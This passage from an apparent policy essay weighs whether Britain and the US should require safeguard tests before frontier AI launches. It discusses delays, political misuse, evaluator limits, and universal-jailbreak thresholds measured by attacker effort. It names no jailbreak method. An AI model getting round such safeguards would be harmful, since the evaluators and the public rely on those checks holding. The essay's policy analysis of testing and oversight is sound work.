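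A safeguard test need not delay a launch for long. As calculated earlier, eight testers could do a 300-hour search in about a week. Repairs, repeat tests and any interruption at the evaluator would add to the delay. If British law had required AISI's highest-risk cyber tests before every launch, the institute's pause could have held up models for two months. A law requiring such tests would need to provide for a second qualified tester or include a rule for what happens when the first can't work.

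Officials who dislike a company could delay its models and cite secret security concerns, a danger that is harder to dismiss after the Fable 5 dispute. Brad Carson, the AI safety advocate who criticised the GPT-5.6 request, wanted a fair and transparent procedure, and Anthropic's bill tries to provide one by requiring a judge and excluding other agencies. The risk of political misuse is a weak argument for leaving things as they are, because American officials have already held back two models without a law designed for the purpose. A gate with published criteria could give them less room for favouritism if it replaced those informal methods.

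Some people doubt that evaluators know enough to make such decisions. Devin Lynch told Cybersecurity Dive that it could be difficult to establish the outcomes CAISI defines as trustworthy and secure. AISI's recent experience supports the doubt. Its staff had planned to use the Zero Energy test for several months, TRT Haber reports, but GPT-6.2 Astra beat it on the first attempt. A law that set a threshold using that test would have needed revision almost immediately.

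The same problem affects safeguard tests. A rule that banned any model with a universal jailbreak would have blocked every system covered by AISI's 2025 report, including ones that could do little damage. Regulators could avoid this by considering both a model's capabilities and the effort needed to jailbreak it, but they would then need a defensible estimate of how much effort is enough. They could start with a simpler rule that an independent team must check the safeguard fixes in the version being released. GPT-5.5 would have failed that requirement at launch, and regulators could have applied it without estimating the number of potential attackers.

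The Tony Blair Institute worries instead that AISI would lose its status as a trusted, independent technical body if it became a regulator. It favours a narrow frontier AI bill but wants AISI to remain outside the regulator. A company might well stop giving testers inside information, such as lists of known weaknesses, if the testers could use it to block the company's product.

Keeping AISI separate would only partly solve this, since a regulator would still want to read its findings. A legal duty to disclose known weaknesses would help, but regulators can't easily prove that a company's engineers have withheld something. Still, guaranteed access could be worth losing some frankness. After September, the institute can't assume staying out of regulation will protect its access.

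A British gate would also have limited reach. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, as the Commons committee acknowledges, and a British order, like one from the Commission, wouldn't stop attackers abroad. These limits are a better argument for international rules, which the committee also wants, than for leaving Britain without a power of its own. Britain is a large enough market that some companies would probably fix a model rather than leave.

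In the United States, the president could veto a binding gate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster after the Democrats' gains in November's elections. He writes that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. But overriding a Trump veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. With 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives, supporters would have to win over 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House. Wiblin expects that to be very hard without weakening the rules, and sees better chances for narrower measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.
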